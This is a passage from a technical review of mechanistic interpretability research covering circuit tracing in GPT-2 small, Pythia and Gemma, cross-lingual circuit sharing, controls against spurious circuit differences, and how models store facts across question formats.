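The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is much easier to compute than loading and can also serve as a practical warning sign. De Varda and colleagues compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B, using entropy to measure how uncertain the model is as it begins to answer. Loading explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, 5.3% in Spanish and 6.0% in Italian, while entropy explained 11.9%, 20.4% and 11.1% respectively. Loading still added information that entropy lacked, and it matched or beat probes that the team had trained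 on 2,000 numeric problems to predict correct answers.

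## Circuits traced prompt by prompt and across languages

Researchers usually build a circuit from scores averaged over hundreds of prompts, and an edge's average can differ from its effect on every one of them. Suppose an edge raises the right answer's lead by 2 when a sentence names the indirect object first, and lowers it by 2 when the sentence names the subject first. Its average effect over an even mixture of the two is zero, so the search drops it. The search will probably also drop an edge that matters a lot on one prompt in twenty. The remaining edges are those that help on most prompts, which makes the behaviour look more uniform than it is.

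In *Query Circuits* (2025), only 30–50% of the edges in circuits for single queries also appeared in a circuit averaged over many queries. Some of this gap may be noise, because scores from one prompt are less stable than an average. But the circuits for an IOI query and five rewordings of it all shared a sub-circuit with the averaged one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) runs a separate search for each sentence template, on the grounds that different templates activate distinct circuits.

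### How ACC++ traces a single prompt

Franco and colleagues trace a circuit for each prompt, without averaging. Their method, ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), needs only one forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model. It explains why a head at one token attends to a particular earlier token. In IOI, for example, it can explain why a name mover at the final "to" attended to "Kelly" and not to "Jack".

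Before attending, a head gives every available token a score:

A′(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d is the residual stream at the destination token d, which the head attends from, and x_s is the residual stream at the source token s, which it may attend to. Ω is the head's query-key matrix, the product of the two weight matrices it uses to compare tokens. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

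Singular value decomposition rewrites Ω as a sum of simple parts, σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, so the score becomes

A′(d, s) = Σ_k (x_d · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_s)

Each part pairs a direction at the destination, u_k, with a direction at the source, v_k. It contributes strongly when the destination token has a large component along u_k and the source token has a large component along v_k. In GPT-2 small the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head has only 64 of these pairs. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, had found that some heads in GPT-2 small communicate through just one or two directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already used singular vectors to trace circuits in the same model.

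ACC++ explains a single attention decision in four steps:

1. It splits the stream at the destination token into the outputs of all earlier components, which is possible because the stream is their sum.
2. It projects each output onto each of the head's directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, and the candidates' contributions add up exactly to the head's scores.
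3. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight.
4. It removes the top-ranked candidate, recomputes the weight, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that made the head attend there.

The same procedure applies on the source side, where removing a candidate means deleting a component's output along one direction from every token the head could attend to.

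The ranking in step 3 uses integrated gradients, a standard way to divide credit for an output among its inputs:

IG_i = ∫ p_s(t) · (C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)) dt

C_ij is the amount that candidate i adds to the score of token j, and p_j(t) is the attention weight on token j when all scores are scaled down to a fraction t of their real size. The integral runs from t = 0 to t = 1. The bracket compares the amount the candidate adds to the chosen token's score with the average amount it adds across all tokens. A candidate gets credit for adding 3 to the score of "Kelly" and nothing to that of "Jack", but not for adding 3 to every score, because softmax responds only to differences.

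The threshold depends on how many tokens the head could attend to. For the English IOI prompts, it is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly, so with 15 tokens available it is 2.5/15, or about 0.17. Franco and colleagues chose this multiple after looking at the spread of attention weights, and they describe it as a heuristic. A lower threshold produces larger graphs.

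To build a whole circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the right name. It traces the attention decisions of the heads among them to find earlier heads, then repeats this for each earlier head until there are none left to trace. An IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 85 nodes and 154 edges on average and takes 5 to 10 seconds to trace. The method's predecessor, ACC, returned 205 nodes and 639 edges.

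ACC++ needs no reference prompts, so it can't produce artefacts like the S2 hacking that distorted the isolated IOI circuit. It also recomputes only one head's attention when it removes a signal, so backup heads can't take over. However, its criterion concerns where a head attends, not what the model answers. Franco and colleagues tested the answers separately and found that ablating traced signals changed IOI performance substantially, while ablating random ones had a much weaker effect.

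### Name order in GPT-2 small, wording in Pythia

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The orders are ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object and B the subject. "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" is ABBA, and starting it with "John and Mary" makes it BABA. The team recorded each circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with the direction it used. They measured the distance between two circuits as 1 minus their Jaccard overlap, then grouped the circuits by repeatedly merging the closest groups.

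GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order (ABBA or BABA), with no clear subgroups for wording. The circuits in Pythia-160M, a small model from a suite made for research, formed more clusters, which followed the wording and showed little sign of splitting by name order. In Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three, circuits for the two name orders tended to separate, but without a sharp boundary, and several clusters mixed name orders and wordings. The prompt changes that matter in one model therefore don't reliably predict which will matter in another.

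Prompts can fall into clearly separate clusters even when the model finds the name in much the same way. Franco and colleagues compared a typical Pythia circuit for "were working at the store" with one for "were commuting to the station". The two were highly similar, and most signals matched almost one to one, with only the names and objects changed. The notable difference was that "commuting to the station" adds a second "to". Head 4.5 marks the later "to" as the one that introduces the recipient, a step that the other wording doesn't require. The clusters here seem to reflect this extra word.

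### Head 9.9 in the two name orders

In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the two name orders also differ in the signals that some heads receive. For each order, the team chose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. They then added up the signals arriving at each head and compared the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Head 5.9 received almost identical signals in both orders. In a few cases, different heads played the same role. For example, the signals head 3.2 received in the BABA circuit closely matched those head 4.7 received in the ABBA circuit. But for head 9.9, the name mover, the similarity was negative on the destination side and near zero on the source side.

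In the BABA prompt, the sentence about Jack and Kelly in the garden, four heads write the "second item" signal onto "Kelly", and head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at the final "to". Because the two match, head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" and copies the name. In ordinary text, the signal was also strong where the items were not people, as in computer code that lists "float x, float y" and a passage on the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2.

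On the ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", head 9.9 instead receives the broader structural cues. In both orders, part of the head's input comes from five MLP blocks that mark the correct name as a proper noun. The word "to" carries the same feature, which increases the head's attention to that name. In the BABA circuit, one of these blocks also feeds the heads that write the "second item" signal.

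It is debatable whether these are two mechanisms, because an earlier experiment suggests that some of the difference is one signal with two values. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10, another S-inhibition head, with a vector along a single singular direction and varied its size on 100 sentences in each name order. At one end of the scale, head 9.9 avoided the first name, and at the other it avoided the second, whichever was the right answer. A single number, positive or negative, can therefore determine which position the name mover avoids. If GPT-2 small uses that number in both orders, the signals will point in opposite directions and their cosine similarity will be negative, even though the mechanism is the same.

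But a flipped sign can't explain everything. Franco and colleagues' clustering records which component writes along which direction and ignores the sign, so a flip alone would make the two circuits look identical. Instead, the circuits for the two orders form separate clusters. A pure flip should also have produced a negative similarity on the source side, but the similarity is near zero. GPT-2 small probably uses one pointer for the position to avoid, together with other inputs that depend on the order of the names.

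### Comparing heads, edges or signals

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Nainani and colleagues that GPT-2 small reuses its whole IOI circuit when a prompt repeats the indirect object. However, the studies used different prompts and different units of comparison. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks. By Franco and colleagues' count, these allow 10,296 edges into attention heads, and 658,944 combinations of an edge and a direction. When the team clustered circuits by components alone, name orders and wordings separated less well than when it used edges. Including each edge's direction improved the separation further. Two circuits can therefore contain the same heads even if those heads receive different inputs.

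Low overlap is expected with finer units because two circuits have more ways to differ, so the distances between GPT-2 small's circuits would mean little by themselves. They are informative because they vary with name order, a pattern that random variation in the traces would not produce. Even so, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits with different structures can implement the same computation.

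Which unit matters depends on what the result is for. A list of heads is enough to switch off head 9.9, but a monitor that reads the direction of the head's input could misread prompts with one name order if its developers calibrated it on prompts with the other.

### What an ACC++ trace leaves out

The largest gap in ACC++ is its treatment of MLP blocks. The ABBA trace doesn't show what led five of them to mark "Justin" as a proper noun, and ACC++ would explain little about the MLP circuits that de Varda and colleagues found for arithmetic. It also doesn't show what a head copied from a token, only why the head attended to it. According to Merullo and colleagues, duplicate-token heads influence what the S-inhibition heads copy, so a trace of attention decisions could miss that link.

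The descriptions of signals are less certain than the graph. For each signal, Franco and colleagues found the 40 passages in a text collection where it was strongest, and a language model proposed a short description. A different model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong passages than for the random ones, after correcting for the number of tests.

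| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, so passing is a modest standard. For a typical Gemma signal, the judge accepted 80% of the strong passages, but about 42% of everything it accepted came from the random set. The pass rate was lowest in the largest model, so it may be even lower in deployed models many times that size. These figures limit how far the explanations can be trusted, but not the clusters, because a signal that fails may still cause a head to attend and the clustering does not use the descriptions.

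The account of head 9.9 deserves some extra caution. It compares one prompt from each cluster. The team used a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to write the descriptions for these two prompts, and Anthropic's Claude helped them pick out the most important paths, so the account is a selective summary of two much larger graphs.

### The same task in four languages

The components also largely stay the same when a prompt is translated, which changes it far more than a new opening clause does. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*The Same But Different*, 2024) tested IOI in English and Chinese on BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model that answers correctly at least 95% of the time in both. They recorded how often each head made a large contribution. The correlation between the two languages was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated English task. They also checked individual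 heads and found that those that detect duplicates, inhibit attention and move names had the same roles in both languages.

Models trained separately on different languages can also develop similar circuits. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same circuit in GPT-2 small and in a Chinese-only model with the same architecture. The Chinese model lacked negative name movers and instead had a head that suppresses the repeated name. The structure of the task may therefore lead models to similar solutions, whatever language they are trained on.

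Franco and colleagues looked at the signals as well. They wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with four wordings and both name orders in each language, and traced them in mGPT, an open multilingual model. Most heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages. With signals included, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, though Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the others. The circuits for a Spanish and an English prompt with the same name order thus tended to be more alike than those for two Spanish prompts with different orders. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits clustered by language but not by name order.

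To test whether the language groups reflected similarities between the languages, the team matched prompts by wording and name order, then averaged the distance between their circuits for each pair of languages. They compared these averages with distances from URIEL+, a database of language features. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 with differences in syntax and 0.88 with distance on the language family tree. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84, and four other kinds of language distance, including those based on sound systems and geography, showed no significant correlation.

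These correlations are high, but four languages make only six pairs, and three of those pair English with a Romance language. The correlation could largely reflect the difference between English and the other three. The prompts also differ in ways that may have little to do with how a model represents a language. The team chose names natural to each language, and the Spanish sentences include "le", a pronoun that marks the recipient before the blank and has no equivalent in the English ones. An extra "to" was enough to change Pythia's circuits within English. Franco and colleagues call the multilingual results suggestive. The evidence for shared components with partly different signals is stronger than the evidence that the differences follow linguistic relatedness.

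### Subject-verb agreement

There is causal evidence that two languages share at least one signal. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied how Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, makes a verb agree with its subject in English and Spanish. They paired prompts that had a singular subject, which should be followed by "has", with prompts that had a plural subject, which should be followed by "have". When they patched activations between the two versions, head 13.7 had the largest effect of any head on the English prompts. In both languages, heads 13.7 and 17.4 favoured the correct verb form, while head 17.7 worked against it.

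Head 13.7 writes the subject's grammatical number along a single direction. The team found this direction with principal component analysis, which identifies the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. Singular and plural subjects fell on opposite sides of the axis in both languages. One neuron in the MLP block of the same layer reads this signal. Its positive activation promotes plural verbs such as "are", and its negative activation promotes singular ones such as "is".

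The team then took the direction from English prompts and added it to the head's output on Spanish prompts with singular subjects, which made the model switch to plural verbs. Subtracting it on prompts with plural subjects made the model switch to singular verbs. The model's other top predictions hardly changed. Gemma 2B therefore uses the same number signal in both languages. The final MLP block contributed more in Spanish and contained neurons specific to languages other than English. In Gemma-2-2B, the English direction weakened the model's preference for the correct Spanish verb with both singular and plural subjects, but fully reversed it only with plural ones.

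This is consistent with the language-specific signals in IOI. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested one signal that carries a single piece of information, while Franco and colleagues counted every signal that affected attention anywhere in the circuit. Two circuits can share the most important signal and still differ in most of the others. The methods also cover different parts of the model. The number signal passes from a head to an MLP neuron, and ACC++ leaves out that step.

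English and Spanish both mark number on the verb, but some languages don't, and a model may need extra components for those that do. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, sentences that go from "Now I walk" to "Yesterday I also", which English completes with "walked" and Chinese completes by repeating the same verb. Head 21.3, which copies the verb, was about equally active in both languages. Head 19.4, which promotes past-tense forms, and the MLP blocks that add the ending were frequently active in English but not in Chinese. The Chinese evidence is weak because the model ranked the right verb first only 26% of the time there.

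Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the question to 29 languages and five families of models. In 24 of the languages the verb changes with the subject, in four it doesn't, and English changes it only in the third person singular. The prompts named a verb and a pronoun and asked for the present-tense form. The team patched each head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, and measured how far this restored the right ending:

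recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Δ is the logit of the right ending minus the logit of the competing one. If Δ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. The team mapped the scores of all heads for each language, then correlated the maps within each model.

Languages that inflect their verbs had similar maps, even when they weren't closely related. A second measure, which counts only the rise in the right form's logit, also works for languages such as Chinese. By that measure, inflecting languages resembled one another much more than they resembled the others. English came closer to them when the verb needed its "-s" ending. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on whether a language requires the same grammatical operation. Noise could also explain the result. When the right form is the same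 for both pronouns, patching may have little to restore, and a map made mostly of small, noisy effects won't resemble other maps. The four languages without agreement didn't resemble one another much either, which fits both explanations.

The maps also provide limited evidence about signals. The main comparison ignores whether a head helps or hinders the right form, so a head with opposite effects in two languages still counts as shared. The team examined where the shared heads attend and found that their attention profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93 across languages. But each profile has only three categories (the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else), and the last category receives about 70% of the attention. Even the average profiles of the inflecting and non-inflecting groups would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

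Sharing looks more limited at the level of individual units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the 1% of units most involved in agreement in a Gemma model, using Russian, Chinese and English. These units overlapped substantially less between languages than within one, and many were specific to one language. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kryvosheieva and colleagues in which the overlap of such units correlates with linguistic distance, which gives some support to the pattern in the IOI circuits.

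Depth in the network explains part of this mixture. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) traced circuits in models trained on different mixes of languages. Early and late layers were mostly language-specific, while middle layers handled several languages together, though the first layer sometimes already linked words with the same meaning across languages. Gemma 2B fits this pattern near the output, where its language-specific neurons sit in the final MLP block, after the head that writes the shared number signal.

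## Controls that separate different-looking circuits from different computations

A circuit may change with the prompt because of the search method rather than the model. Suppose a model has two routes to the same answer. A search for the smallest working circuit will keep only one, and a slight difference between two sets of prompts can determine which. The search can then return different circuits for the two sets even if the model does the same thing on both. This objection applies whenever circuit overlap is used as evidence for a second mechanism.

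### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests the objection on a task that should need only one mechanism. The model reads five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. The words are arbitrary, so their meaning doesn't help, and the rule is the same for common and rare words. The paper sorts words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, and matches the bands for word length. Each prompt uses words from only one band, except in a control condition that samples from all four in proportion to word frequency.

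For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the team ran three searches in each of the five conditions, on newly sampled prompts each time. This gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests the model's edges one by one. It replaces an edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones, and permanently deletes the edge if the output hardly changes. In the models larger than 70M, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Deleting a circuit and keeping the rest of the model reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero.

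At first the circuits seemed specialised. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard measure, a statistically reliable difference in all five models. In the models larger than 70M parameters, the circuits for rare words were also larger. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, compared with 71.7% in the other direction. These results alone might suggest that the models have extra machinery for rare words.

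But circuits from the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the 1.4B model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Most of the variation therefore appears when only the sample of prompts changes. This variation also made little difference to performance, since circuits did about as well on another sample from their band as on their own.

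The team then asked whether the edges that varied did anything specific to their band. They started from a universal core, the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the band the edges came from

A value of 1 means that the added edges help every band equally, and a value near 0 means that they help only their own. In the 1.4B model, the core alone had an accuracy of 0.12. Adding one band's edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, for an efficiency of 97.0%. The lowest efficiency was 81.4%, in the 70M model. The same number of random edges added at most 0.03. (The team describes the added edges as those found in only one condition. However, the gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model,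 so the additions probably included everything outside the core.)

A looser core, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of that gap in every model above 70M parameters. The team calls the mismatch "phantom specialisation", meaning that the circuits differ in structure but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiency between 94% and 99%. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. This time the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and four of the five models transferred better from common words to rare ones. The one-way pattern in the copying task therefore probably came from circuit size, which is another reason not to treat one-way transfer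 as evidence of two mechanisms.

### Swapping internal states between contexts

Interchange interventions test the model without relying on a circuit. The team copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into a run on another prompt and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. Models above 70M parameters did so in at least 94% of swaps between prompts from different bands. The success rate for swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

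These figures come from the layer where swaps worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model and layer 11 of 12 in the 160M model. The stream may already contain the finished answer that late in the network. If so, a successful swap would show that the model stores answers in the same form for common and rare words, but not that it finds them in the same way. The transfer results are better evidence about how it finds them.

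The team did find one real effect of frequency. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, to see when the model settles on its answer. The model settled 78% to 90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61% to 72% of the way through for common words. The team could not identify the cause. Apparently, a model can settle on its answers at different depths for two kinds of input even when their circuits are interchangeable.

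### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The choice of what to ablate can hide a failed transfer. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B but not the edge from head A to head C. An edge-level evaluation keeps the first edge intact and ablates the second. A source-level evaluation keeps both intact, because it preserves all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. It therefore tests a larger circuit than the one the search found.

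In the 1.4B model, the universal core's accuracy rose from 0.12 at edge level to about 0.97 at source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the 70M model. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most circuit studies evaluate at the level of sources or whole components. Their transfer scores may be high because the evaluation restored edges that the new context needed.

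### A case with two known mechanisms

Finding no difference between the bands means little unless the same tests can detect a real difference. The team therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A cue token at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the final token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore require different answers.

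Seven of the models learned both rules. The team tested whether the two rules relied on different parts of each model. In six, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but left the memorised answers intact, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The team then searched for circuits in only these six.

| | Same cue, repeated searches | Different cues |
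|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Transfer | 0.999 (accuracy ratio) | −0.056 (transfer efficiency) |

Circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.141 by chance. The negative efficiency means edges specific to one rule slightly hurt performance on the other. For the word-frequency bands, the lowest efficiency was 0.81.

The tests can thus detect two mechanisms when one depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks, which is about as clear a separation as a transformer allows. In the entity-binding task, by contrast, several mechanisms act on the same prompt and their relative weights change with position. The control doesn't show that the tests would detect such a difference in a pretrained model.

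The tests also could not detect some differences that matter elsewhere. ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at all token positions at once, so it would miss a change in where the model uses that edge. On IOI prompts with a second "Mary", for example, the edges missing from the original circuit began at a new position. The team also did not look at separate features within a component, so head 9.9 of GPT-2 small could receive different signals in the two name orders and still count as shared.

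The transfer test could also miss very small effects. An own-band advantage had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test did find an advantage of 0.016 to 0.029. The team attributes this advantage to how they ablated edges, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, the circuits for the three largest models hardly worked, so there was little accuracy in which an advantage could appear. With average activations, efficiency in the 1.4B model dropped to 66%, although the own-band advantage was not statistically significant. A weak specialisation by word frequency therefore remains possible.

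### Why several circuits can pass the same test

A greedy search tests edges one at a time, with its earlier deletions still in place. If either of two edges can do a job alone, deleting the first changes nothing, so the search discards it. The job then depends on the second edge, so the search keeps it. If the search had tested the second edge first, it would have kept the first instead.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, showed that the order in which ACDC visits attention heads affects which circuit it finds in practice. They ran it several times on IOI in GPT-2 small with the same threshold, changing only the order of the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged about 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

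They also looked for alternative circuits deliberately, with a method that gives every edge a score and adjusts the scores to minimise

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first term rewards doing the task, the second rewards having few edges, and the third rewards circuits without which the rest of the model fails. The λs set the relative weights. The last term penalises edges from circuits already found:

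L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(l_e)

E is the set of all edges, R is the set already used, and σ(l_e) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the search currently favours keeping edge e.

This produced two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. The team found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

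When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. This leaves room to doubt their conclusion that several mechanisms for the same task are active during normal operation. If the second circuit did the task independently in the intact model, the model should still have been able to do it without the first. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the surrounding edges overwhelm the second circuit's effect on the output.

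An isolated circuit can also get the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use. The team's smallest IOI circuit reaches 86.7% accuracy with three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the values that head 10.7 copies, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers identified by Wang and colleagues. These heads make a name less likely when they attend to it. Since the circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, it presumably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would suppress "John" more. If that is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, without the position signals that guide the name movers in the full model.

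Narrow sets of prompts make such shortcuts easier. When the team barred these three edges and searched on both name orders together, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%, but separate searches on each order succeeded. The separate circuits may just output whichever name comes first, or whichever comes second, which is enough when the order is fixed.

Backup components are another source of alternative circuits. McGrath and colleagues described the hydra effect in 2023, in which other components compensate after an important attention head or layer is ablated. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit behave similarly. Such components contribute little until an experimenter intervenes. A circuit search involves thousands of interventions, so the resulting circuit can include components that the intact model hardly uses.

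### Circuits that are consistent but not specific

It can also be a mistake to infer a shared computation from a shared circuit, because two contexts can share components that are needed for almost everything the model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of the prompts.

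They measured consistency as the share of a prompt's selected components that belonged to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared the damage from different ablations:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

They repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons as the units. They used two scoring methods throughout, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is the gradient-based method that Rai and colleagues used for their transfer tests, and RelP passes relevance scores backwards through the layers.

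| Unit | Median consistency (EAP-IG / RelP) | Specificity gap, in points (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

The same whole components recurred across a task's prompts, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on the task almost as much as removing its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance far more than removing another task's, but few neurons recurred across the task's prompts. There were exceptions, such as IOI, where removing the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged.

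The choice of unit can therefore determine whether two contexts appear to share a mechanism. Comparing components may suggest one mechanism for both contexts only because it picks up general-purpose parts, while comparing neurons may suggest a new mechanism for every prompt. The scoring method matters too, since switching it changed the circuit more than switching tasks did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

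### The evidence needed to claim a switch

These results suggest a minimum standard for claiming that a model has switched mechanisms:

- **Repeated extraction.** Researchers should run the search at least three times in each context, on fresh prompts. Circuits from different contexts must differ more than repeats from the same context do.
- **Edge-level transfer.** Each circuit should do worse than the native one in the other context, with only its own edges intact.
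- **Interchange tests.** Internal states from one context should fail to work in the other, at a layer before the model has formed its answer.
- **A positive control.** The same procedure should find a difference in a case where independent evidence has already established two mechanisms.

Seven of the 136 pairs of task versions in the study by Rai and colleagues failed to transfer in either direction. This failure satisfies the edge-level transfer test for different computations, but the pairs only partly meet the standards for repeated extraction and a positive control. The evidence that their computations differ consists of transfer scores, edge overlap and clustering, and does not include an interchange test.

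The noise floor shows how much a circuit's score varies, but not how much the circuit itself would change if it were extracted again. The failures that only just exceeded the floor might not appear in a second search. The overlap figures slightly reduce this concern, since the seven pairs typically overlapped less than circuits from two halves of the same version's prompts. The clustering experiment also included a new search, on regrouped prompts, but it clearly supported only some of the seven.

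The nearest thing to a positive control is the comparison of different tasks. With EAP-IG, 13 of the 20 scores for circuits tested on another task were below 0.30. The transfer test can therefore fail when it should, and it doesn't always fail, since all nine sequence-completion pairs transferred. But Rai and colleagues used these same low scores to infer that the tasks use different mechanisms, without a separate check like the ablations in the two-rule transformers.

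The three pairs that replace names with letters make the best case for a different computation, because the failure recurred in three models from different developers. It also has a plausible explanation. A name prompt ends in "gave a drink to", while a letter prompt ends in "gave a drink to Person". Induction heads attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. "Person" has already occurred three times, each time followed by a letter, so these heads could find the candidate letters directly. They couldn't find the names this way, because the only earlier "to" in the name prompts is followed by "the store". An experimenter could test this explanation by ablating the induction heads at the last token and checking whether the model stops predicting the letters correctly but still predicts the names.

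## The parameters behind a fact under different question formats and languages

In IOI and the box task, the answer is in the prompt and the model only has to select it. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model has to get "Paris" from its weights. People often compare those weights to a database, which holds one record per fact and returns the same answer however the user phrases the query. If the comparison is accurate, a developer can correct or delete a fact once and trust the change to apply wherever the model uses that fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested the comparison across question formats.

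### When a fact becomes available in each format

Their first test follows OLMo-3-7B, an open model, through training using 105 checkpoints. They took 230 facts of five kinds, such as countries' capitals and musicians' instruments, and asked about each in six formats. Three formats require the model to produce the answer by continuing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question. The other three only require it to judge answers by picking the right one of four options, picking the wrong one of two, or calling a statement true or false.

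A fact counts as available in a format from the first checkpoint at which the right answer's average probability over ten wordings exceeds 0.6, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The model counts as having learned a format once a quarter of the facts are available in it. If every format draws on one store, then

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, t̄), E(·, t))

Here E(f, t) is the checkpoint at which fact f becomes available in format t, E(f, t̄) is the earliest checkpoint at which f is available in any other format, and E(·, t) is the checkpoint at which the model learns format t.

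Suppose the model can correctly complete "The capital city of France is" from step 80,000. It learned multiple choice at about step 99,000. If both formats use a single store of the fact, the model should be able to pick "Paris" from four options by then. If it can't do so until step 300,000, the inequality fails for this fact and format.

Elhelo and colleagues left out cases that could not test the prediction, such as the format in which a fact first appeared. Of the remaining 1,031 pairs of fact and format, 47.9% violated the inequality. The rate for the 32B model was 50.3%. Changing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 hardly affected the rate for the 7B model, but at 0.8 the rate for the 32B model fell to 33.5%.

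These rates count a fact that arrives one checkpoint late the same as one that never arrives. A single store could also produce violations if it held some facts more weakly than others, because a weak memory might be enough to recognise "Paris" in a list but not to produce it. The results partly fit this explanation. Facts available in one of the two choice formats met the deadline in other formats only 3% to 42% of the time, leaving aside true-or-false questions. For facts the model could already produce, the range was 40% to 90%. But 10% to 60% of these facts still missed the deadline, which weak memories explain less well.

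The team also tested whether a fact's strength and a format's difficulty can together account for the model's answers:

log p = μ + α_f + β_t + γ_ft + ε

Here p is the probability of the right answer, μ is the overall average, α_f depends only on the fact, β_t depends only on the format, and ε is the variation between wordings. The term γ_ft covers anything specific to one fact in one format, and the team argues that it should be zero if there is a single store. They rejected the hypothesis that it is zero at every checkpoint, and its share of the variance rose from 4% early in training to 23% in the final model. But a log-probability can't rise above zero. Well-known facts might come close to that limit in every format while lesser-known ones fall short only in the hard formats, and γ_ft would then differ from zero even with a single store. The checkpoint results therefore rule out a single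 store that is equally accessible from every format, but not one that is more accessible from some formats than others.

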